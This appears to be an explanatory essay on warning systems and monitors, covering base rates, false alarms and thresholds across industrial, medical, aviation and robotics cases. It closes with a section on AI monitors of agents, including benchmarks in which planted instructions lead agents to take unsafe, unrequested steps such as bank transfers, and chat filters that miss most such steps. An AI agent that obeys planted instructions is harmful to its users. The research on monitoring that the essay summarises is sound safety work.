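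The supervisors also had reasons to rely on the alarms. They couldn't see the flow rate in two of the three pipelines, or even whether fuel was flowing. Shortly before the explosion, the flow into the site from one of these two pipelines rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without their knowledge. A tank could be filling from a pipeline while it emptied into road tankers, so its level was hard to predict and a steady reading was less suspicious. The only screen could show only one tank in full at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of the stack, behind four others. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts with no fixed breaks.

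The control room staff didn't fully trust the equipment. They brought in a small alarm clock, partly to remind them when a tank was nearly full, and one supervisor asked for a second independent switch because the gauge was becoming unreliable. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the tank came back from maintenance at the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle again. They didn't always log the fault, so the operations manager didn't know how often the gauge stuck.

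To test the independent switch, staff raised a lever to simulate a full tank and then returned it to the horizontal position. The lever could also drop below horizontal, a position meant for tanks where the switch had to detect a low level. On Tank 912, that lower position disabled the switch. A padlock should have held the lever in place, but the contractors who installed the switch seem to have thought it was only there to prevent tampering, and they left it off. Nobody on the site knew that a test could therefore leave the switch disabled.

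According to the Competent Authority, the site depended more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often inoperable. Managers did not look at the two problems together. They also kept Tank 912 in use for almost three months in 2004, although they knew that its previous switch wasn't working.

An alarm that compared the level with the expected flow might have caught the stuck gauge. The Competent Authority says that later versions of the gauging system could do this. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the installed version could already compare a tank's intended movement with its actual movement, but operators had not been using this function as they should, and it appears that nobody had set it up correctly for Tank 912 that weekend.

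### The same switch, twenty times as many accidents

A calculation shows how much the risk can grow when staff use a backup as the normal control. In this example, a level switch stops a tank from overflowing. The switch breaks unnoticed at a rate r of 0.02 a year, or once in 50 years on average. Staff test it at an interval T of one year and repair it if it is broken. D is the number of demands a year, meaning occasions when only the switch can prevent an overflow.

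A broken switch does no harm until there is a demand. What matters is therefore the chance that a demand comes after the switch breaks and before the next test. If a time s remains until the test and demands arrive at random, the chance of no demand in that time is e^(−Ds), so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−Ds). The switch is equally likely to break at any point between two tests, so s can be anything from zero to T. Averaging over all these values gives the chance that a breakage leads to an accident, and multiplying by the rate of breakages gives the accident frequency:

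accidents per year ≈ r × [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT)]

If staff watch the level and stop the flow themselves, they might need the switch only once in ten years, so D is 0.1 per year. If they fill the tank once a week and rely on the switch to stop the flow every time, D is 52 per year.

| | Switch as backup | Switch as normal control |
|---|---|---|
| Demands per year | 0.1 | 52 |
| Chance that a breakage leads to an accident | 4.8% | 98% |
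| Accidents per year, tested yearly | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Accidents per year, tested monthly | 0.00008 | 0.015 |

With a yearly test, the switch allows about one overflow in 1,000 years as a backup and about one in 50 years as the normal control, or twenty times as many. When the switch is a backup, a breakage stays hidden for half a year on average, so the switch is broken about 1% of the time. With 0.1 demands a year, that gives 0.001 overflows a year. When the switch is the normal control, almost every breakage causes an overflow, because the next filling is never more than a week away. The overflow rate can't go much higher, even though demands are 520 times as frequent, because each breakage can cause only one overflow before someone repairs the switch.

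Testing more often, the usual remedy, also becomes much less effective. Monthly tests make the switch about twelve times safer as a backup, but they reduce accidents by only about a fifth when it ends every filling. If tests and fillings happen at random times, staff would have to test the switch about ten times between one filling and the next to get back to one overflow in 1,000 years. Testing just before each filling would work much better, because an overflow would then happen only if the switch broke during that filling.

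The formula assumes that r is small and constant, that a test finds every fault and causes none, that repairs are immediate, that nobody steps in when the switch fails, and that use doesn't wear the switch out. Operating the switch can also cause it to fail, for example when a contact sticks as it closes. If this happened once in 10,000 operations, it would add 0.00001 accidents a year with 0.1 demands a year and about 0.005 with 52. These accidents rise in direct proportion to demands, without the limit that applies to hidden breakages.

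Buncefield broke several of these assumptions. The gauge on Tank 912 stuck 14 times in 102 days, a rate of about 50 times a year. Many of these faults were probably harmless, because the tank wasn't close to full or a supervisor noticed in time. But each time the gauge stuck unnoticed during a long filling, the switch was the only protection left. In the formula, a test restores the switch to working order, but at Buncefield a test could disable it. If a test leaves the switch disabled, every demand leads to an overflow until someone discovers the fault, and further tests of the same kind don't help. The Competent Authority repeats an earlier lesson from an American refinery explosion, that protection against overfilling should be independent of normal monitoring and should not depend on operators responding to alarms.

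### Drivers who stop looking over their shoulder

Many cars now have a blind-spot monitor, which lights a warning near the mirror when another vehicle is alongside. The driver should still look before changing lanes. For *Vehicle Owners' Experiences with and Reactions to Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2018), the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, surveyed owners of recent cars. About a quarter of those who used blind-spot monitoring, or a similar warning for reversing, felt comfortable relying on it without looking for themselves. Nearly 80% of owners with blind-spot monitoring misunderstood its limits. Some believed, for example, that it could reliably detect cyclists or vehicles passing at high speed. These answers describe what drivers felt and believed, so they don't show how many had stopped looking.

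Even if many drivers had come to rely too much on the warnings, there might still be fewer crashes overall. *Effects of blind spot monitoring systems on police-reported lane-change crashes* (2018), by Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found about 14% fewer lane-change crashes among cars with blind-spot monitors than among cars without them. Her earlier work found about 27% fewer rear-end crashes among cars with forward-collision warnings. Both comparisons include crashes caused by over-reliance, so the warnings seem to have done more good than harm. However, the cars are now about a decade old, and drivers may depend more on newer systems that work better. A similar example from aviation is the ground proximity warning system, which tells pilots that they are about to hit terrain. Wiener and Curry report that such accidents fell dramatically after the system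 became compulsory in 1974, even though pilots often complained about its false alarms.

A lower total can hide an increase in one kind of crash. Suppose that on 100 occasions a driver starts to change lanes when something is in the way. On 90 of these it is a car that a blind-spot monitor can detect, and on ten it is a cyclist or a fast motorcycle that it can't. Drivers who look miss 5% of each kind, and the monitor misses 2% of the cars. Without monitors there are five collisions. If every driver has a monitor and a quarter of them stop looking altogether, those who still look have about 0.6 collisions per 100 occasions, and those who don't have 11.8. The average is 3.4, about a third lower than without monitors, but collisions with cyclists and fast motorcycles rise from 0.5 to 2.9.

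The numbers are invented, and few drivers ignore their mirrors completely, but the example shows why the hazards a warning system can't detect matter so much. If drivers stop looking, their protection against the cars the monitor can detect falls at worst to what the monitor provides alone, which may still be better than what they had by looking alone. But they lose all protection against other hazards, because looking was the only way to notice them.

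Drivers can also carry the habit into a car without a monitor, as the reservist may have done in the C-130. A comparison like Cicchino's would count any resulting crash against that car, making the monitor look slightly better than it is.

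## Do false-alarm rates and accuracy carry over to a new use?

Engineers measure a warning system's accuracy on a particular set of cases, and that accuracy may not carry over to a new use with different cases. Precision can fall sharply because the mix of cases has changed, even if the system responds to each kind of case exactly as before. The hit rate and false-alarm rate may also change, and the old threshold may no longer be the best one.

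### The same monitor with a rarer hazard

Suppose a monitor checks N cases and the base rate is b, so that bN of the cases are real hazards. With a hit rate of h, it alerts on hbN of them. The other (1 − b)N cases are harmless, and with a false-alarm rate of f it alerts on f(1 − b)N of those. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = hb / [hb + f(1 − b)]

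The monitor from the opening example has a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. If 10% of cases are real hazards, its precision is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or 67%. If only 0.1% are, its precision is 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.04995), or about 1.8%. The table shows the results for 100,000 cases.

| Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Hazards among silent cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
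| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% | 1 in 87 |
| 2% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% | 1 in 467 |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 1 in 9,500 |

An alarm from this monitor always multiplies the odds of a hazard by h / f, which is 18, so if the hazard is very rare, the odds are still low after an alarm. Silence is more reassuring when the hazard is rarer, so it becomes less reassuring if someone moves the monitor to a place where the hazard is more common.

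### When the monitor's own rates change

The calculation above assumes that h and f stay the same, but both are averages over different kinds of cases. Suppose the monitor detects 95% of severe hazards and 45% of mild ones. If nine in ten hazards are severe, its hit rate is 90%. In a new setting where only half are severe, the hit rate falls to 70%.

The false-alarm rate can change for the same reason. Suppose the monitor alerts on 2% of ordinary harmless cases and 32% of harmless cases that look like a hazard. If 10% of the harmless cases are look-alikes, f is 5%, but if 40% are, f is 14%. When h and f both change and the base rate stays at 10%, precision falls from 67% to 36%, even though the monitor is the same. A new base rate is easy to put into the formula, but finding the new h and f requires testing the monitor on the new cases.

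### Where to set the threshold

Suppose engineers can run a monitor at either a sensitive or a strict threshold. The sensitive threshold has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, while the strict one has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. In 100,000 cases, they would get these results.

| Base rate | Threshold | Hazards missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Sensitive | 1,000 | 4,500 |
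| 10% | Strict | 4,000 | 450 |
| 0.1% | Sensitive | 10 | 4,995 |
| 0.1% | Strict | 40 | 500 |

If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the sensitive threshold is much better at the higher base rate. The strict threshold is better at the lower base rate, because 30 extra misses do less harm than about 4,500 extra false alarms. But if a miss does 1,000 times as much harm, the sensitive threshold is better at both base rates.

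An alert is generally worthwhile when p / (1 − p) is greater than F / M, where p is the probability of a hazard in the case at hand, F is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm an alert would prevent. If M is 20 times F, an alert is worthwhile when p is above about 4.8%. M depends on the response as well as the hazard. If the response works only half the time, M is half as large and fewer alerts are worthwhile.

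Designers usually choose sensitive thresholds. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes this to a fail-safe approach that aims to miss as few critical events as possible. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* points out that earlier warnings also have lower precision, because the threat has more time to go away by itself. A threshold or warning time that suits the original job may not suit a new one in which the hazard is rarer or the response does more harm.

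### Fetal heart monitoring in low-risk births

Cardiotocography (CTG) records a baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions during labour. Midwives and doctors look for patterns that suggest the baby is short of oxygen. They may then do a blood test or deliver the baby quickly by forceps, vacuum or caesarean.

Guidelines generally recommend continuous CTG for women at increased risk of complications. For healthy women with straightforward pregnancies, the World Health Organization and Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommend listening to the baby's heartbeat at intervals, according to *Intermittent auscultation fetal monitoring practice in different UK birth settings*. Many hospitals use continuous monitoring anyway, and *When Evidence Fails to Change Practice* reports that it is used in more than 85% of American labours.

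*Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)* (Alfirevic, Gyte and colleagues, 2017) combined 13 trials involving over 37,000 women. Twelve of them compared continuous CTG with listening to the baby's heartbeat at intervals. The table gives the risk with CTG divided by the risk with listening, so 1 means no difference, with the 95% confidence interval in brackets.

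| | Low-risk births | High-risk births |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths around birth | 0.87 (0.29–2.58) | 1.04 (0.62–1.74) |
| Seizures in newborns | 0.36 (0.16–0.79) | 0.67 (0.36–1.24) |
| Caesareans | 2.06 (1.24–3.45) | 1.91 (1.39–2.61) |

In low-risk births, CTG had no clear effect on deaths, but only 11 of about 16,000 babies died, which is too few to show anything but a very large effect. CTG did seem to prevent seizures, which affected 8 of 12,579 monitored babies and 23 of 12,596 others. It also doubled the rate of caesareans, but this figure comes from two trials with about 1,400 women in total.

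The new use therefore partly worked, but it had drawbacks. More surprisingly, the trials don't show CTG doing better in high-risk births, for which guidelines recommend it. The disappointing results may therefore be due more to CTG itself than to the change of population. Low-risk births also weren't an entirely new use. Alfirevic and colleagues say that hospitals introduced CTG mainly because they believed it would prevent death and brain injury in otherwise healthy babies.

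The number of extra interventions depends heavily on how staff respond. Across all the trials, Alfirevic and colleagues calculate that staff would have to monitor 667 women to prevent one seizure. That would lead to 15 extra caesareans if 3.6% of women would otherwise have had one, and 61 if 15% would have. But in a large, well-conducted trial in Dublin, CTG prevented about 2.3 seizures per 1,000 births with only about 2.2 extra caesareans, an increase that could be due to chance. Forceps or vacuum births also rose by about 19 per 1,000. Women in Dublin had one-to-one care, and staff could check a worrying trace by testing the baby's blood. The review found little sign that access to this test explained the differences between trials.

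Precision is very low if the hazard is lasting brain damage. In the Dublin trial, about 0.17% of the children had cerebral palsy. At that base rate, even the example monitor with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate would have a precision of only 3%. *Uncertain value of electronic fetal monitoring in predicting cerebral palsy* (1996) compared affected children with randomly chosen controls, drawn from 155,636 children born in four California counties. Alfirevic and colleagues cite a "false positive rate" of up to 99.8% from this study. That must be the share of alarms that were false, because if it were the false-alarm rate f, almost every healthy baby would set off an alarm. Precision was therefore as low as about 0.2%. Anyone comparing monitors needs to check which of the two a published rate refers to.

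Some of those alarms may have correctly signalled a lack of oxygen but looked false afterwards because a quick delivery prevented the damage. Randomised trials avoid this problem by comparing outcomes for all the babies in each group.

A normal trace is more informative than an abnormal one. According to *Intermittent Auscultation for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Surveillance*, a 2026 bulletin, a normal trace strongly predicts that the baby is well oxygenated, while most abnormal patterns have low precision for acid in the baby's blood, a sign of oxygen shortage. We would expect this from the formula when the hazard is rare.

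Newer evidence concerns a shorter test, a 15- to 20-minute CTG given to low-risk women when they arrive in labour. *Revisiting the Value of Admission Cardiotocography in Term Pregnancies* (Tome, Lovers and colleagues, 2025) combined five trials with 16,341 women. Between 21.5% and 32% of the traces were abnormal. If three babies in 1,000 were in serious danger and the test identified all of them, no more than 1.4% of the abnormal traces would come from babies in serious danger.

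Women who had the test were 23% more likely to go on to continuous monitoring (interval 5% to 44%), and their babies did no better. Tome and colleagues conclude that earlier worries about extra caesareans "appear overstated". They estimate a 9% increase, but the interval runs from a 14% decrease to a 37% increase, which includes the 20% increase that a 2017 review reported. None of the trials was large enough to detect an effect on rare outcomes such as death.

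### Home breathing monitors and sudden infant death

A home breathing monitor sounds an alarm when a baby stops breathing for too long or, on many models, when the baby's heart slows. Doctors once hoped these monitors would prevent sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), in which an apparently healthy baby dies without explanation, because they thought pauses in breathing preceded these deaths. If they had been right, the monitors would have detected an early stage of the new hazard, SIDS.

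The evidence doesn't support the assumption that false-alarm rates and accuracy carry over to a new use. *Home Cardiorespiratory Monitoring in Infants at Risk for Sudden Infant Death Syndrome*, a 2022 review, describes a group of 180,017 infants. Of these, 163 had proven apnoea (dangerous pauses in breathing) and 503 died of SIDS. Only five of the infants who died of SIDS had proven apnoea.

If earlier apnoea is treated as an alarm for SIDS, its precision is 3%, meaning that 3% of babies with apnoea went on to die of SIDS. Its hit rate is 1%, because 498 of the 503 babies who died had no earlier apnoea. Babies with apnoea were about eleven times as likely to die of SIDS as the average baby in the study, too large a difference to be a coincidence. But a real link can be almost useless for prevention when so few of the victims show the warning sign.

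The Collaborative Home Infant Monitoring Evaluation, an American study of the events that set off monitors, recorded 1,079 infants for a total of 718,358 hours, or about four weeks each. According to *A perspective on SIDS pathogenesis*, pauses in breathing and slow heartbeats were fairly common even among healthy babies born at term. Only premature babies had more of them than healthy term babies, and only until 43 weeks after conception, which is before the age when SIDS is most common.

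The monitors also miss some events that might matter. Conventional models detect central apnoea, in which the brain fails to signal the breathing muscles. They detect obstructive apnoea, in which the baby tries to breathe but air can't get through, only if the heart slows or blood oxygen falls. According to the 2022 review, obstructive apnoea seems to be relevant to SIDS.

Doctors don't recommend the monitors for preventing SIDS. A small benefit would be hard to rule out by experiment. At the death rate in the large study, a trial would need about 17,000 babies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting even a halving of deaths. But the reason for expecting a benefit has largely gone. *Real Time Apnoea Monitoring of Children Using the Microsoft Kinect Sensor* lists cases where a home monitor may still be warranted, such as premature babies with prolonged apnoea and children who need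 breathing support. In those cases the monitor detects the hazard itself, and someone at home can respond.

### A hospital risk score and COVID-19

The Epic Deterioration Index is a score in the medical-record software that the company Epic sells to hospitals. It estimates the risk that a patient on a ward will die or need an unplanned move to intensive care. The score updates every 15 minutes, according to *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration*. During the pandemic, researchers tested whether it worked for COVID-19, a disease unknown to its designers.

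Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) collected these tests in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. They compared the tests by the chance that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated had a higher score than one who didn't. Random scoring would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1.

In a University of Michigan study, the index's ability to rank patients carried over almost perfectly to COVID-19. It scored 0.80 for 607 COVID-19 patients (interval 0.76–0.84) and 0.80 for 21,740 other patients (0.78–0.82). In another study of 500 COVID-19 patients, it scored only 0.63 (0.57–0.68), lower than in any of the tests on other patients. That result appears to come from the chest-radiograph study, which used the highest score in each four-hour period, so this method may explain some of the difference.

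A hospital may need a new threshold even if a warning system still ranks patients well. In the Michigan study, 20.6% of the COVID-19 patients deteriorated, compared with 4.2% of the others. If an alert had a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 9% in both groups (the values that Patel and colleagues list for a threshold of 41 at a group of Yale New Haven hospitals), its precision would be about 59% for COVID-19 patients and 20% for the others, so staff would have more reason to believe an alert for a COVID-19 patient. But the lack of an alert would be less reassuring, because 1 in 8 COVID-19 patients without one would go on to deteriorate, compared with 1 in 43 of the others.

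Raising the threshold to 54 at the Yale New Haven hospitals would have more than doubled precision but cut the hit rate from 50% to 24%. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what staff do when they get an alert. A quick visit from a nurse uses few resources, whereas moving a patient to intensive care could fill the last free bed.

The number of times the monitor checks each patient also matters. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023) examined over 5 million predictions for 13,737 patients, an average of more than 360 each. The index had acceptable accuracy when each prediction was judged separately, but poor accuracy when each hospital stay was judged as a whole. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% per prediction would give about 30% of healthy patients at least one false alarm over 360 independent predictions.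 Successive predictions for the same patient are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the rate per prediction can still greatly understate how many patients have a false alarm during their stay.

The formula can also reveal errors. For one group of COVID-19 patients, Patel and colleagues list a hit rate of 39%, a false-alarm rate of 20% and a precision of 74%. The formula gives a precision of 41% at that group's base rate of 26.3%. At least one of the numbers must be wrong or refer to something different.

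Across all its tests, the deterioration index averaged 0.79, close to the 0.80 from Epic's own tests. Epic's sepsis model, which predicts a dangerous reaction to infection, averaged only 0.65 (0.61–0.70), well below Epic's reported range of 0.76 to 0.83. Its results varied from 0.54 to 0.72 between hospitals. These hospitals were using the sepsis model for its intended purpose, so even a change of hospital can reduce accuracy.

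### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

An alarm prevents harm only if someone acts on it. If a monitor detects 90% of hazards and people respond to 90% of its alarms, they act on 81% of the hazards. If a new use produces so many false alarms that people respond to only 40% of alarms, they act on 36% of the hazards, even though the monitor still detects 90%.

False alarms should mainly reduce compliance (acting on an alarm), since people learn that an alarm usually means nothing. Misses should mainly reduce reliance (relaxing when there is no alarm), since people learn to keep checking for themselves. A new use can disrupt either compliance or reliance. In low-risk births most alarms are false, and a breathing monitor that misses most of the danger of SIDS may give parents a false sense of security.

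Wickens and Colcombe tested this on student pilots, who did a tracking task similar to flying while watching for traffic conflicts with the help of an alert. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied with alerts less, but their tracking improved. One possible reason is that a more sensitive alert misses fewer conflicts, so the pilots could safely give more attention to the tracking task when it was silent. They may also have spent less time dealing with alerts.

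Experiments with drivers have given mixed results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) describes two experiments on spotting road hazards. In the first, the warnings sometimes missed a hazard, and in the second, they also gave false alarms. People in the second experiment ignored the warnings, which fits the idea that false alarms reduce compliance. But they ignored even the fairly reliable warnings, whereas earlier studies found that people responded better to more reliable ones.

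The same article cites other simulator studies in which drivers complied with warnings about equally often despite different false-alarm rates. In one, false alarms even had an advantage over perfect alarms, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard. Low compliance can therefore help if people continue to look for hazards themselves, but it is dangerous if they have no other way to notice them.

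### Looking for a "cry wolf" effect in air traffic control

People may stop responding to an alarm after too many false ones, which is called the "cry wolf" effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, note that the effect has been partly blamed for some aircraft collisions. They looked for it among working controllers, who had far more at stake than volunteers in a simulator.

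For their conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), the researchers used radar tracks from around 497 conflict alerts to judge whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course or height, how long this took and whether the aircraft lost their required separation. They found 47% of the alerts were false. But controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore a true one or to respond late, and their aircraft didn't lose separation more often.

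Controllers often acted before the alert sounded. They could see the traffic on their screens, so they didn't have to judge from the sound alone whether the danger was real. This probably protected them from the cry-wolf effect, and suggests that they weren't waiting for the alert to find conflicts. A train driver who cancels a warning horn out of habit may have much less information about what set it off.

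This is good evidence against the claim that false alarms always lead people to neglect alerts, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. Only about 260 of the alerts were true, so the study could easily have missed a rare failure to respond. Facilities also differ in traffic, staffing and training, any of which could hide the effect of false alerts. The results apply to controllers who handle traffic between airports, where there may be more time to spot a conflict early than near a runway.

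False alerts can do harm even when nobody ignores a real one. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts for flights between airports were nuisances, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. The estimates were based partly on how often and how quickly controllers responded, so they may include some real alerts that controllers wrongly ignored. An earlier report, *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), recommended changing both the alert programs and how the alerts are presented. That advice is compatible with the findings of Wickens and colleagues, because an unnecessary alert still takes up a controller's time.

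The share of false alerts in their study, 47%, is also low compared with what some controllers get. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from upper airspace in West Africa over 11 months, nearly one a day. Experts classified 313 of them as false, so precision was about 0.6%. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* warns that controllers could start to disregard alerts, especially if other alarms use the same sound. With only two real alerts in 11 months, it would be almost impossible to tell from the records whether controllers had started to disregard them.

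## Do AI monitors work on tasks they were not built for?

Developers can give an AI monitor a new task just by feeding it new inputs, but whether it still works depends on how closely the new hazard resembles the old one. In one set of tests, chat filters caught over 80% of the unsafe steps that AI agents took when the danger lay in the user's request, but as few as 2% when it lay elsewhere. Even a monitor that detects failures well can do more harm than good if people let it stop the system it watches.

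### Four kinds of monitor

- A content filter reads messages and looks for listed kinds of harm, such as threats of violence. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard are language models that developers trained to classify what people ask a chatbot and what it answers.
- A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares what a system receives with what it has handled before, and alerts when the difference is large.
- A failure detector for a robot estimates whether the robot is about to fail at its task. It may measure something simple, such as how long the arm has hardly moved, or use a network trained on the internal states of the model that controls the robot.
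- A check on an agent's actions examines each step before it takes effect. An agent is an AI model that uses tools, for example to send emails or change a database.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can raise false alarms and miss failures. When a robot is picking up a cup, a new tablecloth may set off the detector even though the robot can still do the task, and a familiar scene won't set it off even if the robot is about to drop the cup. FIPER, one of the robot monitors that Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues describe, combines this kind of detection with a measure of how uncertain the control model is about its next movements.

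### Chat filters that watch agents

In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on records of agents at work. They labelled each step as safe, controversial or unsafe, and each monitor had to judge the step from what had happened up to that point. The records came from three existing sets of tests. In AgentHarm, the user asks for something harmful. In AgentDojo, the user's request is innocent, but an outsider has planted instructions in material that the agent reads. ASB includes both planted instructions and tools that are themselves harmful.

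The table gives the hit rate, then the false-alarm rate. Mou and colleagues report the hit rates, and the false-alarm rates follow from their accuracy figures and the number of steps of each kind. Controversial steps count as unsafe.

| Monitor | AgentHarm | ASB | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (chat filter) | 81%, 18% | 15%, 8.5% | 22%, 3.8% |
| Qwen3Guard (chat filter) | 85%, 31% | 8%, 3.3% | 2%, 1.5% |
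| GPT-4o (general model) | 96%, 78% | 60%, 29% | 100%, 62% |
| TS-Guard (built for agents) | 97%, 46% | 94%, 4.0% | 89%, 7.4% |

AgentHarm is closest to the filters' original job, because the danger is evident in the user's words. Both filters kept a high hit rate there but also raised many false alarms. On AgentDojo, a step such as a bank transfer may look ordinary and be unsafe only because the user never asked for it, so a filter trained to recognise harmful language has little evidence to use.

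The two filters failed differently on AgentDojo. Qwen3Guard's alarms were almost useless because they were nearly as likely on safe steps as on unsafe ones. Llama Guard's alarms were still informative, since they were almost six times as likely on unsafe steps. But the lack of an alarm meant very little, since 25% of the steps it didn't flag were unsafe, compared with about 29% of all steps.

GPT-4o, a general-purpose model used as a monitor, had the opposite problem on AgentDojo. It caught every unsafe step but also flagged 62% of the safe ones. According to Mou and colleagues, several monitors judged harmless steps unsafe merely because the record contained planted instructions.

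TS-Guard is the best example of transfer in these tests. Mou and colleagues trained it on part of ASB and on a fourth set, but not on AgentDojo, where it caught 89% of unsafe steps with a false-alarm rate of 7.4%. AgentDojo's cases came from a different source than the training data, but the task was the same. TS-Guard did worse on AgentHarm, where its false-alarm rate was 46%. Some of these results depend on labels that TS-Guard's own developers assigned. In AgentHarm, 315 of the 525 steps they counted as unsafe were only controversial.

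People can also use a filter in a new language or subject. Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, but a user can't infer from this how well it works in any particular one, and a good average could hide a poor result in a rarely used language. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a collection of tests covering many subjects, scores filters on false alarms as well as hits, because a filter that flags nearly everything would otherwise look excellent. It also notes that many commercial filters give only a verdict, without the underlying score. People who reuse such a filter may be unable to adjust its threshold, even if they know the hazard is much rarer in their own setting.

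### A check for change is not a check for danger

Checks built for agents can also go wrong when people use them to find something slightly different. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) studied agents that read a database record, decide what to do and then update the record, which someone else may have changed in the meantime. A standard safeguard gives each record a version number and blocks the agent's update if the number has changed since the agent read the record.

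The agent's operators want to detect danger, but this check also detects harmless changes. Suppose an agent is about to release a dataset that has passed its quality checks. The version number changes if a later quality check fails, which makes the release unsafe, but it also changes if an auditor adds a note, which leaves the release as safe as before.

In 1,600 scripted cases where the change was harmless, the version check blocked the agent 80% of the time. A stricter check that reacted to any change in the system blocked it every time. A third check, which tested the conditions that make the action safe, such as whether the data had passed, never blocked it. All three prevented every unsafe change under the conditions they were designed for. But when Zheng and colleagues added five hazards outside the third check's stated conditions, it missed all five. It tested only those conditions,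 which let it ignore harmless changes but also made it miss the new hazards.

Where the check got its information also mattered. It let through unsafe changes in 4.9% of decisions when it used the version number the AI model had written in its proposal, but none when it used the number the surrounding software had recorded. An altitude alerter has the same weakness, because it relies on the pilots to enter the right altitude.

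A low false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee a large benefit either. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a set of 580 test scenarios, a check built for agents disturbed 0.5% of the runs that were going well but rescued only 19.9% of the failures.

### Detecting a failure and deciding to stop

Researchers usually test a failure detector by letting the robot finish its task and then comparing the alarms with the outcomes. This shows whether the detector recognised the failures, but not what would have happened if someone had acted on an alarm. Stopping the robot when the alarm sounds is a new use for a monitor built to predict failure, and it needs a separate test.

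Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues could run such a test because their simulated robot arms could restart from saved points. They saved a point every eight or ten steps and restarted from it several times, letting the robot either carry on or make a scripted recovery move. In the recovery move, the robot pauses, lowers and releases any object it is holding, and draws back before trying again. They produced 128,340 of these continuations from 1,562 runs. They checked the method by replaying 3,000 saved states under the original conditions, and every replay matched the original run.

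The recovery move often did more harm than carrying on when the researchers deliberately weakened one of the control models. With the stronger of two levels of disturbance, 51 of 87 failed runs had at least one point from which carrying on had a reasonable chance of success, compared with 41 for the recovery move.

The researchers calculated the penalty for a third response, stopping the robot and starting again, rather than simulating it. They counted each restart as one unit and scaled the penalty for time so that a typical successful run counted as a tenth of a unit. One of their monitors raised an alarm when the arm had barely moved for too long. Its results for one control model show that a monitor can be a good detector even when stopping the robot at its alarms is a bad decision.

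In 1,000 runs, about 137 would fail. The monitor would catch 121 of these, on average at step 133 of 220, saving an average of 87 steps. By the study's conversion, that is equivalent to about 0.09 restarts per caught failure, or 11 in total. But the monitor would also stop 63 of the 863 runs that were going to succeed. Each false alarm adds the equivalent of about 1.24 restarts, because the robot has to be reset and try again, and the new attempt may fail. Together, the false alarms add about 78 restarts, seven times what the monitor saves.

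The highest false-alarm rate at which stopping pays for itself is

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × d × s / c

where p is the share of runs that fail, d is the hit rate, s is the saving from each failure caught and c is the cost of each false alarm. Here it comes to 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.09 / 1.24, or about 1%. The monitor's actual rate was 7.25%.

Two other monitors missed this limit in different ways. The first was a network trained on the control model's internal states. It ranked failing runs well above successful ones, and this ranking carried over to tasks kept out of its training. But the threshold, which the researchers had chosen to give 5% false alarms, gave 26.5% on those tasks, averaged over three versions of the network. Acting on its alarms would have added about half a restart per completed task.

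The second monitor asked the control model for eight possible next movements and raised an alarm when they disagreed. Its false-alarm rate was only 2.3%, just low enough for a monitor to be useful if it caught every failure at the first step. This one missed some failures and caught others late. Although the false-alarm rate alone would have suggested a benefit, acting on the alarms added an estimated net 0.0235 restarts per completed task, a small increase over the total of about 0.26 without a monitor.

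A timer that stopped every run at step 168, regardless of what the robot was doing, did better than the monitor that detected lack of movement. Its estimated penalty was 0.004 restarts per completed task, compared with 0.084 for the monitor, and could have been zero.

Across 15 combinations of monitor and test set, five standard measures of detection and timing produced 61 favourable results out of 75. But in the cost comparison, no monitor did better than leaving the robot alone. One reason for the difference is that every failed run lasted until the 220-step limit, so counting steps separated failures from successes perfectly. When the researchers scored the movement monitor only on the early part of each run, its score fell from 0.98 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance.

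Stopping did save money in some cases where failures were common. With the weakened control model, the trained network produced savings in three of six tests, with the best result where 34% of runs failed. The formula explains why, since p / (1 − p) is more than three times as large at 34% as at 14%. Using the recovery move instead of a restart also cut the net cost of acting on alarms by a factor of 3 to 13, but not enough to show a clear benefit with the stronger control models.

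These results don't justify ignoring robot alarms, because a failure in the simulation only wasted time. If a failing robot could crush a hand, catching the failure would be worth far more than 87 steps, and many more false alarms would be acceptable. However, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that an immediate stop can also be dangerous when a robot is balancing or carrying a load.

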